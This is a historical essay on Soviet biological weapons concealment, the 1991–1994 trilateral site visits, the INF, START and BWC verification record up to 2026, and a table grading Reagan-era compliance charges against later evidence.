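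Waller proposed that Washington give Russia aid for chemical disarmament only if it respected the rights of the scientists and the journalists who reported their claims, and that Washington treat any prosecution as a sign of a continuing cover-up. Foreign pressure probably helped Mirzayanov, since the government dropped a case that had become an embarrassment. But cutting off the aid would have delayed the destruction of stored weapons. A government may also prosecute someone for revealing a lawful secret, so an arrest should prompt an investigation but does not prove a violation.

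Uglev saw that the details experts would need to confirm an insider's story might also let someone else make the weapon, a problem that better legal protection would not solve. He feared that corrupt officers would sell the formulas, and he wanted Russia to put the new compounds under strict international control before they leaked. He and his colleagues offered to meet any qualified Russian agency, but the authorities prosecuted him instead. An insider with information like his needs a confidential way to reach technically competent people outside the program, and outside the country if the government is hiding the program.

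Inspectors would still have to get into the laboratories. Mirzayanov had criticized the Chemical Weapons Convention but later urged the US Senate to approve it. In a letter to Senator Richard Lugar, which the Federation of American Scientists published, he wrote that he had come to see the treaty as the best way to get at covert programs.

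## What Soviet internal papers show about the cover-up and its motives

Defectors such as Alibek could describe the biological weapons laboratories, but they knew much less about what Soviet leaders had been told or why those leaders lied. The papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who worked on arms negotiations, provide some of this information. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents eight of them in translation, dated from December 1989 to August 1990, when Moscow was still denying that it had a biological weapons program.

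### The argument over Sverdlovsk

After Pasechnik defected in October 1989, Soviet officials expected difficult questions. The earliest of the eight papers, a draft reference note dated December 19, concerns persistent questions at home and abroad about the 1979 anthrax outbreak. According to the note, senior officials had discussed the matter and decided to keep blaming natural causes. But its author hinted that the military compound might have been involved. The note shows that the government chose to repeat its story while at least one official had doubts about it, but it isn't an admission of what happened at Compound 19.

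On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution that was slightly more open. The ministry proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information with the United States. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on January 10, writing that there had been no accident at the compound and that exchanging information would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons.

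Yazov's memo is good evidence of who blocked disclosure and what arguments he used, but its account of the accident cannot be trusted, because the map of the victims and the autopsies contradict it. Yazov may have been lying or repeating what his subordinates told him. Either way, the military was telling the Central Committee the same false story it told foreigners.

The Foreign Ministry gave way the next day, when Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members still complained that he should never have circulated the draft, because he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. Their complaint makes little sense unless there was something to disclose, although it gives no details of a program. One of the two was Katayev, who took part in the cover-up and also preserved the record of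 it.

### The protest and Zaikov's letter

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow. They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Bessmertnykh's detailed notes show what the Soviet government heard and when, but not whether the charge was true.

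In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg dated the protest to mid-March, but he almost certainly meant mid-May. In the same testimony he counted as many as fifteen Western appeals to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze, starting in May 1990. His earlier slides for a book talk, posted by the University of Maryland (2013), also put the first protest in May.

The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry, wrote a three-page letter to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze at Gorbachev's request. Leitenberg's slides quote Zaikov as writing that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them". The recipes were for biological agents, so this statement alone described a violation of the BWC.

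The letter is much less reliable as a history of the program. Hoffman calls it "very selective", and Leitenberg found that it mixed real information with disinformation and a claim that the United States was doing the same thing. It therefore shows that Gorbachev knew of illegal weapons by May 15, 1990, and that his officials were misleading him about them.

### The answer to Baker

On May 17 Secretary of State James Baker rode with Shevardnadze to Zagorsk, a monastery town outside Moscow, with only two interpreters in the car. Baker handed him a short paper on the program. As Baker remembered it, Shevardnadze said "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Zaikov had addressed his letter to Shevardnadze two days earlier, so unless the letter had not yet arrived, Shevardnadze already had reason to think it was true.

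Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. At the end of the month, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write the reply that Shevardnadze would deliver on August 1. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (Shevardnadze, 1990), said that no current Soviet activity breached the convention and that "We have no biological weapons." The final text, *Biological weapons*, kept both denials. It added that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and ordered rigorous compliance, and it proposed joint research on defense against biological weapons. Both versions offered visits to any facility the Americans had named.

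The two versions show that officials prepared the false answer together and revised it. The answer was narrower than the claim Yazov had defended in January, because it covered only the present and not the program's history. It was still untrue, since production was continuing, according to Leitenberg's slides, and officials expected it to go on until mid-1991. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, writing that "Lying is always unproductive."

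The Foreign Ministry's other senior diplomats were not fooled either. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote a formal response to the protest, and Alibek took it to Karpov. According to the University of Maryland slides, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibek's memoir words the remark differently, but the meaning is the same.

### What Gorbachev knew

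Very few people had a full picture of the program. At the virus center in Koltsovo, about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was offensive. Papers for the leadership referred to biological weapons as "Special Problems." Leitenberg's slides list only four people who "know everything": Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Shevardnadze is not on the list, and in 1990 he had to seek more information for his talks with Baker.

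A larger group knew that the program existed. The Politburo was already discussing it in November 1986. In July 1989, Yuri Kalinin, who headed the supposedly civilian drug organization Biopreparat, promoted biological weapons to a Politburo commission as a poor man's atom bomb. Katayev's notes of that meeting compare costs of $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological. The notes appear in slides by Hoffman, posted by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011).

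Leitenberg told Congress that the Politburo papers show with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive program. In the same testimony, he said that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. Hoffman, more cautiously, considers Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's letter unclear.

There is no real doubt that Gorbachev knew about the program after he received Zaikov's letter, so what he then told Western leaders was a lie. On June 8, 1990, he told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that the Soviet Union apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". According to Leitenberg's slides, he first promised Western leaders that he would find out about the program, then said that there was none.

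The evidence that Gorbachev knew about the program before 1990 is strong but less direct. From November 1986 the Politburo he led was planning to destroy stocks of biological weapons, and it is hard to see how he could have missed this. But he may well have believed that the program was shrinking. The Politburo set an 18-month schedule for the destruction, and the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat kept obtaining extensions until 1990. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, credit him with trying to end the program. If his subordinates deceived him about its size and progress, he bears less of the blame for how long it lasted, but that does not excuse his telling Bush and Thatcher that it did not exist.

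Gorbachev was also losing the power to overrule the people running the program. In 1990 and 1991 he faced food shortages, independence movements in the Baltic republics and a challenge from Yeltsin, and he turned for support to the army and the KGB, the two institutions with the most to lose from disclosure.

### Whether Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating

The text of the original decision to expand the biological weapons program is still secret, and the Central Committee documents on the program that researchers have obtained begin in 1986, about fifteen years after that decision. Explanations of the motive therefore rely on later testimony. Soviet officials' own explanation was that the United States had kept its program.

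Some Soviet officials probably believed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas cites the historian Raymond Garthoff on a secret decree of August 1967, which called for Soviet preparations in response to American work on chemical and biological weapons. The United States did have a biological weapons program then. After it ended in 1969, the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that it was still running. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

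None of this shows that the belief caused the decision. The tour took place after the Central Committee had approved the expansion, and the KGB never gave the scientists any evidence. Zilinskas thinks Soviet intelligence chiefs must have known the American program was over. Soviet accusations also don't reliably show what Soviet leaders believed. Moscow had accused the United States of using biological weapons in Korea, and Central Committee documents from 1953 show that it knew the charge was false.

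Leitenberg suggests nearly the opposite motive, that Soviet leaders saw the end of the American program as a chance to gain an advantage. The same official could not have had both motives, but different officials may have had different ones.

### The American double agent

The United States had encouraged the suspicion through an FBI and Army disinformation campaign that ended with a double agent claiming that America had a covert program. The campaign began with Operation Shocker, a deception about chemical weapons that included some documents on botulinum toxin. The Americans later used several agents, including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for them, to mislead Moscow about which biological agents they had chosen for weapons.

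Oversight of the operation was poor. Henry Kissinger chaired a committee that was supposed to supervise all covert operations, but some FBI operations were exempt. The White House learned of the scheme after the FBI described it to a State Department group and someone there told the National Security Council. Leitenberg does not know whether the Americans then sent a final message to correct the lie or went silent. The affair resurfaced only after Pasechnik defected and one of his remarks led the CIA to study what the Soviets had believed after 1969.

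Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News, that the disinformation "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program. Two years later Leitenberg testified that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both statements can be true if they concern different decisions. Soviet leaders could have decided to violate the convention for other reasons, then made more anthrax than they otherwise would have because they thought the Americans were making it too.

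But the claim about anthrax has little support. The false messages did arrive while Soviet officials were considering the expansion, but Leitenberg found no mention of the disinformation in the available Politburo documents or in any account of the 1971 decision, and none of his informants had heard of it. The secret files could still show an effect. For now, his 2014 view is better supported than the 2012 "may have", which is best read as a conjecture.

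### Scientists, generals and the chance of being caught

The best-supported explanation for the new program's form is that scientists wanted money for molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who promoted the expansion, was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten drugs, adding, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas concedes that the quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg much the same about Ovchinnikov's motives.

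In about 1971, Ovchinnikov and three colleagues sent the Central Committee a memorandum asking for a huge military program based on techniques that barely existed. One of the three, Aleksandr Baev, later dated the start of genetic engineering to experiments published in 1972 and 1973. The request therefore looks more like a bid for research funds than a response to a military need. In 1974 the government issued a second, civilian decree to develop biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. But the scientists' wish for research funds does not explain why the state also paid for anthrax factories and bomblets.

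For those, the scientists needed a military sponsor. They found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological program and had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and it tended to copy any new American military technology. Brezhnev's Politburo left such choices to the military, so a few determined people could get their way.

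There is much less evidence of demand from the armed forces as a whole. According to Leitenberg's slides, the Defense Ministry was unenthusiastic about the new program and partly kept to its older methods of breeding pathogens. Former scientists suggested that the weapons were for use against survivors of a nuclear war or against China, but none of them had the clearance to know. Leitenberg says the result may have been an arms acquisition program "run amok", with vast research and production but weak means of delivery. That description fits Kalinin's efforts in 1989, when he was still trying to persuade the leadership that the weapons were worth having after almost two decades of expansion.

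Confidence that the program would stay secret made breaking a treaty without inspections seem low-risk, though it was not a reason to want biological weapons. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the program secret among the factors behind the decision. Soviet actions when that confidence weakened support him. The Politburo took up the subject in November 1986 because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the machines that filled the bomblets, which an inspector could recognize as parts of a weapons program, but keep the research, which could pass as civilian or defensive. The military was slow to act, and Leitenberg found that the destruction apparently began only in late 1989, around the time Pasechnik defected.

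## What inspectors could and could not establish on site

The Politburo had worried about foreign inspectors since 1986. In January 1991, a team of fifteen from the United States and Britain visited four Biopreparat institutes, guided by what Pasechnik had told British intelligence. Much of what they saw fitted his account, and they left more suspicious than when they arrived, but they could not prove that the institutes worked on weapons.

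Two participants, one from each side, later described the visits. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is the account of David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the visiting team. Alibek and Handelman give the hosts' version, as Biopreparat had sent Alibek to escort the visitors.

### Four institutes in January 1991

Gorbachev invited the two governments in 1990, but diplomats then had to agree on the sites, the size of the team, vaccinations, recording equipment and the length of each visit. Kelly complained that these long negotiations gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Alibek confirms this. He had Obolensk and Koltsovo completely disinfected, and Biopreparat had already removed what evidence of weapons research it could from Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad.

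Kelly and Alibek differ on who chose the sites. Kelly says the visitors wanted institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Alibek recalls that Kalinin told him to decide which ones Biopreparat could "sacrifice". Both may be right, since the two sides had to agree on the list and Alibek included Leningrad because he expected the visitors to insist on it. The list left out the plants at Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk, whose large fermenters Alibek considered unmistakable evidence. The Defense Ministry refused to open any of its facilities. The visitors therefore saw four of about forty Biopreparat facilities and none of the military ones.

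The inspectors had two days at each institute, and their hosts tried to waste that time. The bus driver had instructions not to hurry, and the directors gave long lectures and served large lunches.

| Institute | What the visitors met | Soviet explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lyubuchany, near Moscow | Mostly theoretical and defensive work, according to Alibek | None needed |
| Obolensk | No access to aerosol chambers or plague laboratories; signs of explosions in another chamber | Quarantine rules; marks left by hammers |
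| Koltsovo | Technical staff who said they worked on smallpox | Senior officials contradicted them |
| Leningrad | Aerosol chambers and an enclosed milling machine | Agricultural research; grinding salt |

At Obolensk the director warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. Kelly called this excuse spurious, and Alibek agrees. He writes that after the disinfection the visitors could have walked through "in shirtsleeves", though they had no way of knowing that.

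Elsewhere in the compound, Christopher Davis, who led the British group, asked to see a building marked on his map. The guide claimed to have lost the key to one room, then said the light bulb had burned out, and finally tried to grab Davis's flashlight. When Davis lit the room, he saw dents and pits in the walls near the door, like those fragments from an explosion would leave. The guide said workers had made them with hammers while fitting the door.

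The guide had forgotten his script. Alibek's staff were supposed to admit to the explosions and say that they were studying aerosols to protect soldiers. That answer would have been much harder to refute, because the dents were good evidence of explosions in the room but not of their purpose.

Samples might have helped more. When the visitors asked to take some at Koltsovo, Alibek said he had no instructions and offered to seek permission if they would wait. They did not press him. He and the institute's director had feared that the team would bring equipment to detect viral DNA. Such equipment would have found smallpox, which only laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow were then supposed to hold, so a positive result would have been hard to explain as routine research.

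Davis told Alibek over dinner that the team did not believe a word they were hearing, and Hoffman reports that the visitors left with "even deeper suspicions". Biopreparat correctly told the Military-Industrial Commission that the visitors could prove nothing, so a skeptic in 1991 would have had to take the team's word. Russia's 1992 declaration to the United Nations confirmed the team's suspicions about three of the four institutes.

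### The Soviet team in the United States

Moscow had asked for return visits, and in December 1991 a Soviet team of thirteen, including Alibek, toured four American sites. Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and Pine Bluff in Arkansas had all belonged to the American weapons program before 1969. The fourth site was a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania.

At Fort Detrick the visitors asked about a round building that Soviet intelligence had identified as a possible test chamber. Their hosts drove them to it. Inside was a heap of gray powder, which the Americans said was road salt, and a Soviet colonel tasted it and confirmed that it was. The official in Leningrad who explained the milling machine had also said "salt", but that answer was false, and the Soviets did not let their visitors check it.

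By the time he left Pine Bluff, Alibek was convinced that the American program was over. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while he estimated that the Soviet program had two thousand. Some of his military colleagues were still looking for signs of an American program. One had climbed onto a laboratory bench to remove ceiling tiles, and another climbed a water tower.

According to Alibek, Kalinin told a member of the team before the visit to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons. The team's ten-page report contained no such evidence, so Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that it did. The report and summary went to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the military's biological weapons directorate to continue offensive research.

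Alibek's account flatters him, so it calls for some caution, but Kelly also reports that Moscow accused the Americans of keeping a mothballed capability. The accusation had some basis, because the visitors had seen old fermenters, derelict filling lines and test grids at Dugway that still worked, which the Americans had used for defensive tests around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The American hosts had an innocent explanation for the grids, but the hosts at Obolensk had also offered innocent explanations for nearly everything there.

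### The Trilateral Statement

More defectors reported that work was continuing under Yeltsin. After new protests from London and Washington in August 1992, officials of the three governments met in Moscow on September 10 and 11. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) reproduces their joint statement, in which Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its test site, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut the programs' research funding by 30 percent.

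Russia also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and taping, as long as visitors respected proprietary information. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow.

The statement promised much less about military sites. The three governments agreed only to set up working groups to "address" several subjects, including reciprocal visits to military facilities. Russia was therefore committed only to discussing visits to the sites that mattered most, and the discussions could fail without Russia breaking a promise. Leitenberg went further than the text in his 2014 testimony when he said that Russia had committed itself to opening the Defense Ministry's biological weapons facilities.

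The two sides also described reciprocity differently. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik 1992) quotes a senior American official who said that Russians could visit civilian laboratories in the United States only if the first visits in Russia went well. The joint statement contains no such condition, and it does not settle whether Russia would host as many visits as the United States and Britain combined or as many as each. American and British officials wanted to investigate one country's violation, and equal numbers of visits made little sense for that purpose.

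### The visits of 1992 to 1994

The first event under the statement was an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. For four days in November 1992, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian academics on the commission looked on. The commission concluded that the institute was currently doing nothing improper. Kelly writes that the observers were deeply frustrated by the superficial inquiry and by the work still going on at the institute.

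The two governments then visited four Russian sites, two in October 1993 and two in January 1994, according to a ministerial answer in the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1999). The minister would not name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, but by 2002 Kelly had identified them as Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk, which they had visited once before. An earlier answer, in Hansard (1994), gave a total of five sites because it included the 1992 visit.

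By then access was no longer unrestricted. A May 1993 agreement on proprietary rights limited sampling and recording and introduced "managed access", under which a host may protect some secrets but is supposed to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. The Russians also defined each site by its legal boundary. Other organizations of concern shared the locations at Berdsk and Omutninsk, so the visitors could enter those organizations' buildings only by giving up visits elsewhere.

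The visits still produced evidence. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams found signs of activity after 1975 that made little sense for ordinary factories, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapon-filling lines. Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed that Pasechnik was accurate about the places he described, but had not produced a "smoking gun". The teams sent classified reports to Washington and London but gave the Russians none, so the three governments never had a common set of findings.

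In February and March 1994 Russian teams visited two Pfizer drug plants, an animal disease laboratory off Long Island and Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in, which shows that refusing inspectors is not always a sign of guilt. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, so the Russians had a real reason to ask questions there. Its managers, with government advisers present, handled the requests comfortably and showed that the site had done nothing the BWC prohibited.

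### How the trilateral process ended

Negotiators next tried to agree on rules for visiting military sites. In London in April 1994, the Americans and British presented confidential accounts of their own former weapons programs, and the Russians gave nothing in return. The Russand presentation in Moscow that autumn fell well short of what the other two expected. The draft rules limited each visit to two days and again let the host define the site narrowly. The Russians also wanted to discuss American and British facilities in other countries. No Western team entered a Russian military laboratory under the process.

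Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators caused the talks to fail between 1993 and 1996, while Yeltsin took no interest. Kelly blames a collective loss of will more. The last step he records is a letter that the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, sent in April 1996 to Secretary of State Warren Christopher, who never answered it. Russia's refusal to open its military sites was the main cause of the failure, but Washington also stopped pursuing the matter when it had other business with Moscow that was easier to conclude.

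Outsiders later got into many of the civilian sites by paying to convert them. Leitenberg found that American and European aid brought enough access to the former Biopreparat and agricultural facilities to give assurance that their work was now legitimate. Kelly, however, thought in 2002 that such programs rarely clarified past activities or gave convincing evidence of present compliance, and he noted that many of the old directors were still in charge.

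### Why inspectors got further in Iraq

Kelly, who went on to lead inspections in Iraq, thought that in both the Soviet and Iraqi cases a government denied everything and hid the evidence until an important defector exposed it, then admitted part of the truth. This gives the inspectors slightly too little credit, because Iraq first admitted to making biological agents on July 1, 1995, about five weeks before Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former weapons chief, fled to Jordan.

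Site visits alone had not produced that admission. Inspectors from UNSCOM, the United Nations commission created to disarm Iraq, visited the main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991 and were told that it made animal feed. The breakthrough came from records of Iraq's foreign purchases. In 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. It said this was for its hospitals, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year, and it could not show where many tons had gone. Iraq still denied having filled any weapons, and admitted doing so only after Kamel left.

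UNSCOM also had a far stronger mandate than the trilateral teams. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered the country to declare its weapons and accept inspections, including at military sites, and Iraq had no right to inspect anyone in return. The inspectors returned for more than seven years, long enough to compare successive Iraqi accounts. The Council also kept an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq had disarmed. Nobody could have imposed such terms on Russia, which had nuclear weapons and a veto in the Council. Import records would probably also have revealed less about Biopreparat, which largely supplied itself.

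Iraq's later history shows the risk of the opposite error, believing that a program continues after it has ended. In 2002 Kelly thought it only "remotely possible" that both countries had really ended their programs. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had probably destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s. Iraq had kept poor records and lied so often that inspectors could not verify the destruction. Its failure to account for material was good evidence that it had once had a program, but much weaker evidence that it still had weapons.

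### Counting missiles

Inspectors under the nuclear missile treaties had an easier task, because they went to declared places and counted declared objects that had no civilian use. Under the INF Treaty, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first and 10 by the end. The inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

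START and its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, also let inspectors check warheads. Under New START, inspectors at a missile base chose one missile, and the hosts had to show how many warheads it carried without revealing their design. Repeated inspections would probably expose large-scale cheating. Suppose that 3 of the 30 missiles at a base carried more warheads than declared. An inspection of one missile chosen at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation. If the cheating continued at the same rate, 20 inspections would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one.

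This arithmetic works only for missiles on the list, so it would not have helped with the unlisted SS-23s in Eastern Europe. Inspectors at biological sites had no list, and no treaty limit on fermenters to compare with their count.

### The 9M729 cruise missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles permanently, but its inspections ended in May 2001, after thirteen years. By the American account, Russia began flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. In July 2014 the United States published a finding that Russia had violated the treaty.

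Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how he believed Russia had concealed the violation. The treaty allowed a party to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher, well beyond the 500-kilometer limit, and then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Either test could pass as lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

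The charge therefore depended on showing that both launchers had fired the same missile. The United States kept its evidence secret, so outsiders could not check it, although NATO members endorsed the finding in December 2018. Russia acknowledged the missile after American officials named it publicly in 2017, but said its maximum range was 480 kilometers. In January 2019 it invited foreign military attachés to see the launcher and the missile's canister. The Americans reasonably stayed away, since a closed canister shows very little about how far a missile can fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

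INF inspections ended in 2001, but continuing them would probably not have caught the tests, because they covered listed sites and gave inspectors no right to attend a cruise missile's test flights. Regular visits might have made it harder to deploy the missile at former INF bases, and they would have kept experienced inspectors in contact with their hosts. But the best evidence of the missile's range came from watching its flights, which remote sensors do better than inspectors.

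### Where verification stands in 2026

The trilateral visits had a lasting effect on the BWC. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. According to Kelly, Pfizer's anger spread through the American drug industry and contributed to Washington's rejection of the draft in July 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the traditional approach to verifying arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (Dando and Whitby, 2025). *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes how the Americans tried to end the negotiators' mandate that December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close.

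Mahley had a point, since the 1991 visits had shown how easily staff at a dual-use laboratory could explain their work as peaceful. Kelly, who favored better verification, also doubted that any procedure devised so far could determine whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. But even badly obstructed visits had confirmed much of what Pasechnik said, so inspections could be useful without providing certain proof. Rissanen adds that an agreed system would give states a legitimate way to investigate alleged violations and leave less room for unsupported accusations.

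The convention still has no verification system in 2026. Its members resumed formal discussion of verification after a review conference in 2022, but UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023) reports that they did not agree on what the word meant. The experts in UNIDIR's *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (2024) disagree on some of the questions that divided the trilateral negotiators. Two define verification as something that states must agree on collectively, while a third, Littlewood, argues that a single country or region can do it and that it need not be reciprocal.

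Inspection of strategic nuclear arms has stopped as well. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, under its own counting rules, and allowed 18 inspections a year. The two governments suspended those inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year after expiry, but his offer did not include inspections. Each side now monitors the other's strategic arms from outside, as in the 1970s, and New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites no longer applies.

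## How the American charges of the 1980s score against later evidence

Evidence from defectors, inspections and Soviet documents has resolved some of the American charges, but many others remain almost as uncertain as they were in 1987. Between January 1984 and December 1987 the Reagan administration sent Congress five compliance reports. The first covered seven issues, and a secret directive that Reagan signed in February 1985 covered nineteen. He cleared the Soviet Union on two of the nineteen, the conversion of an old missile submarine to carry cruise missiles and the dismantled SS-7 missile sites. That December the administration changed the SS-7 finding to a violation.

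The table includes every issue on which the administration alleged or suspected a breach. It leaves out the missile-defense potential of Soviet air-defense missiles, where officials found the evidence "insufficient", and the quick reloading of missile-defense launchers, which they called "ambiguous". A charge is borne out if later evidence confirms it, partly borne out if only a narrower version holds, and contradicted if later evidence shows it was probably wrong. All other charges are undecided.

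| Charge | Agreement | Grade | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive biological weapons program | BWC | Violation (1984) | Defectors, Russia's 1992 admission, the Stepnogorsk plant | Borne out |
| Toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | BWC, Geneva Protocol | Violation (1984) | Other laboratories found no toxins in suspect samples; the yellow spots were bee feces | Contradicted |
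| Krasnoyarsk radar | ABM Treaty | Almost certain (1984), violation (1985) | Soviet admission in 1989 | Borne out |
| Movable missile-defense components | ABM Treaty | Potential violation (1985) | Private Soviet denial in 1987 | Undecided |
| Testing air-defense components with missile-defense ones | ABM Treaty | Probable violation (1985) | None decisive | Undecided |
| Missile-defense radar parts at Gomel | ABM Treaty | Violation (1987) | None decisive | Undecided |
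| Preparing a nationwide missile defense | ABM Treaty | "May be preparing" (1985) | Katayev's papers show research without a commitment to deploy | Contradicted |
| SS-25 as a second new missile | SALT II | Probable (1984), violation (1985) | Soviet data exchanged under START | Borne out |
| Encrypting telemetry | SALT II | Violation (1984) | Effect on verification still unclear | Undecided |
| Hiding which launcher the SS-25 used | SALT II | Violation (1985) | None decisive | Undecided |
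| Having more than 2,504 missile launchers and bombers | SALT II | Violation (1985) | Dispute over converted bombers | Undecided |
| Keeping SS-16s at Plesetsk | SALT II | Probable (1984) | Katayev's papers and Russian histories conflict | Undecided |
| Basing Backfire bombers in the Arctic | Soviet pledge made with SALT II | "Inconsistent" with the pledge (1985) | None decisive | Undecided |
| Building more than 30 Backfires a year | SALT II | "Evidently exceeded" (1987) | None decisive | Undecided |
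| Using old SS-7 sites for the SS-25 | SALT I | Violation (December 1985) | None decisive | Undecided |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Likely (1984) | On-site measurement in 1988, published Soviet yields | Contradicted |
| Radioactive venting across borders | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Violation (1985) | None decisive | Undecided |
| Inadequate notice of the Zapad-81 exercise | Helsinki Final Act | Violation (1984) | Washington's own narrower account in 1987 | Partly borne out |

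Seven of the eleven undecided charges concern the SALT agreements. Reagan stopped observing those limits in 1986, so neither government had much reason to keep arguing about them. Several of the seven concern one missile, the SS-25.

Some of the disagreements were small, such as the one over the cap of 2,504. According to a December 1985 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Michael Krepon complained that the new compliance report ignored Soviet steps to dismantle SS-11 launchers and Bison bombers. Officials answered that the secret version covered those steps and that the Soviet Union was still slightly over the cap. Their count rejected a Soviet claim that some old Bisons had become refueling tankers.

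### The suspicion of a nationwide missile defense

The charge that the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defense of its territory was potentially the most serious of the nuclear charges, because a working defense could have weakened American deterrence. It was also the vaguest. From 1985, the administration used the same sentence in one ABM Treaty finding after another to state that Soviet activities "suggest" the Soviet Union "may be preparing" such a defense.

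Some of the evidence for the American charges came from lawful activities. In March 1987, Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* reported that the Soviet Union had begun building three more large radars, which would increase its total by half. Reagan accepted that the treaty allowed their locations and orientations. But they would duplicate existing coverage, and he inferred that their main purpose was to detect and track missiles. That inference did little to support the charges, because early-warning radars also detect and track missiles.

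In *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, Reagan (1987) added a new charge that December. In March, American analysts had spotted parts of a Flat Twin missile-defense radar, and a van from the same kind of system, at an electronics plant in Gomel, about 550 kilometers southwest of Moscow. The parts had apparently come from the Sary Shagan test range, where the Soviet Union had been dismantling such equipment. The administration called this a violation because the treaty confined missile-defense components to test ranges and one deployment area. It also said the parts were probably not there to defend Gomel. An electronics plant could have had other uses for a dismantled radar, and whether unassembled parts count as a deployment is a matter of interpretation.

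The administration based its suspicion on the "aggregate" of these activities. Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if each independently supports the same conclusion. But most of these activities could also be explained by the Soviet military's modernization of its warning radars, its air defenses and the missile-defense system around Moscow, the only one the treaty allowed it.

The Soviet leadership also rejected the charge in private, in a memorandum of November 21, 1987, published by the National Security Archive. The memorandum denied that the warning radars were a foundation for a nationwide defense, that air-defense forces were acquiring a missile-defense role, and that the Soviet Union was deploying mobile missile-defense radars. The denial deserves some weight because the signatories did not deny the Krasnoyarsk breach. But one of them, Defense Minister Yazov, later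 misled the Central Committee about Sverdlovsk, so a private denial like this is weak evidence on its own. Podvig's work on Katayev's papers supports it by showing that the missile-defense program of 1985 was for research.

William Lee, a former American intelligence analyst, argued the opposite in the 1990s. He said the Soviet Union already had a nationwide defense, in which air-defense missiles such as the SA-5 and SA-10 took targeting data from the large warning radars. His argument is better than the one in the compliance reports because it describes a particular system. But it depends on how well the missiles could have hit long-range warheads, and the administration thought the evidence on that "insufficient". The warning radars would also have supplied only rough positions. Lee's case is a good reason to leave the question of the air-defense missiles open, but it does not show that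 Moscow had decided to build a nationwide defense, which is what the charge implied.

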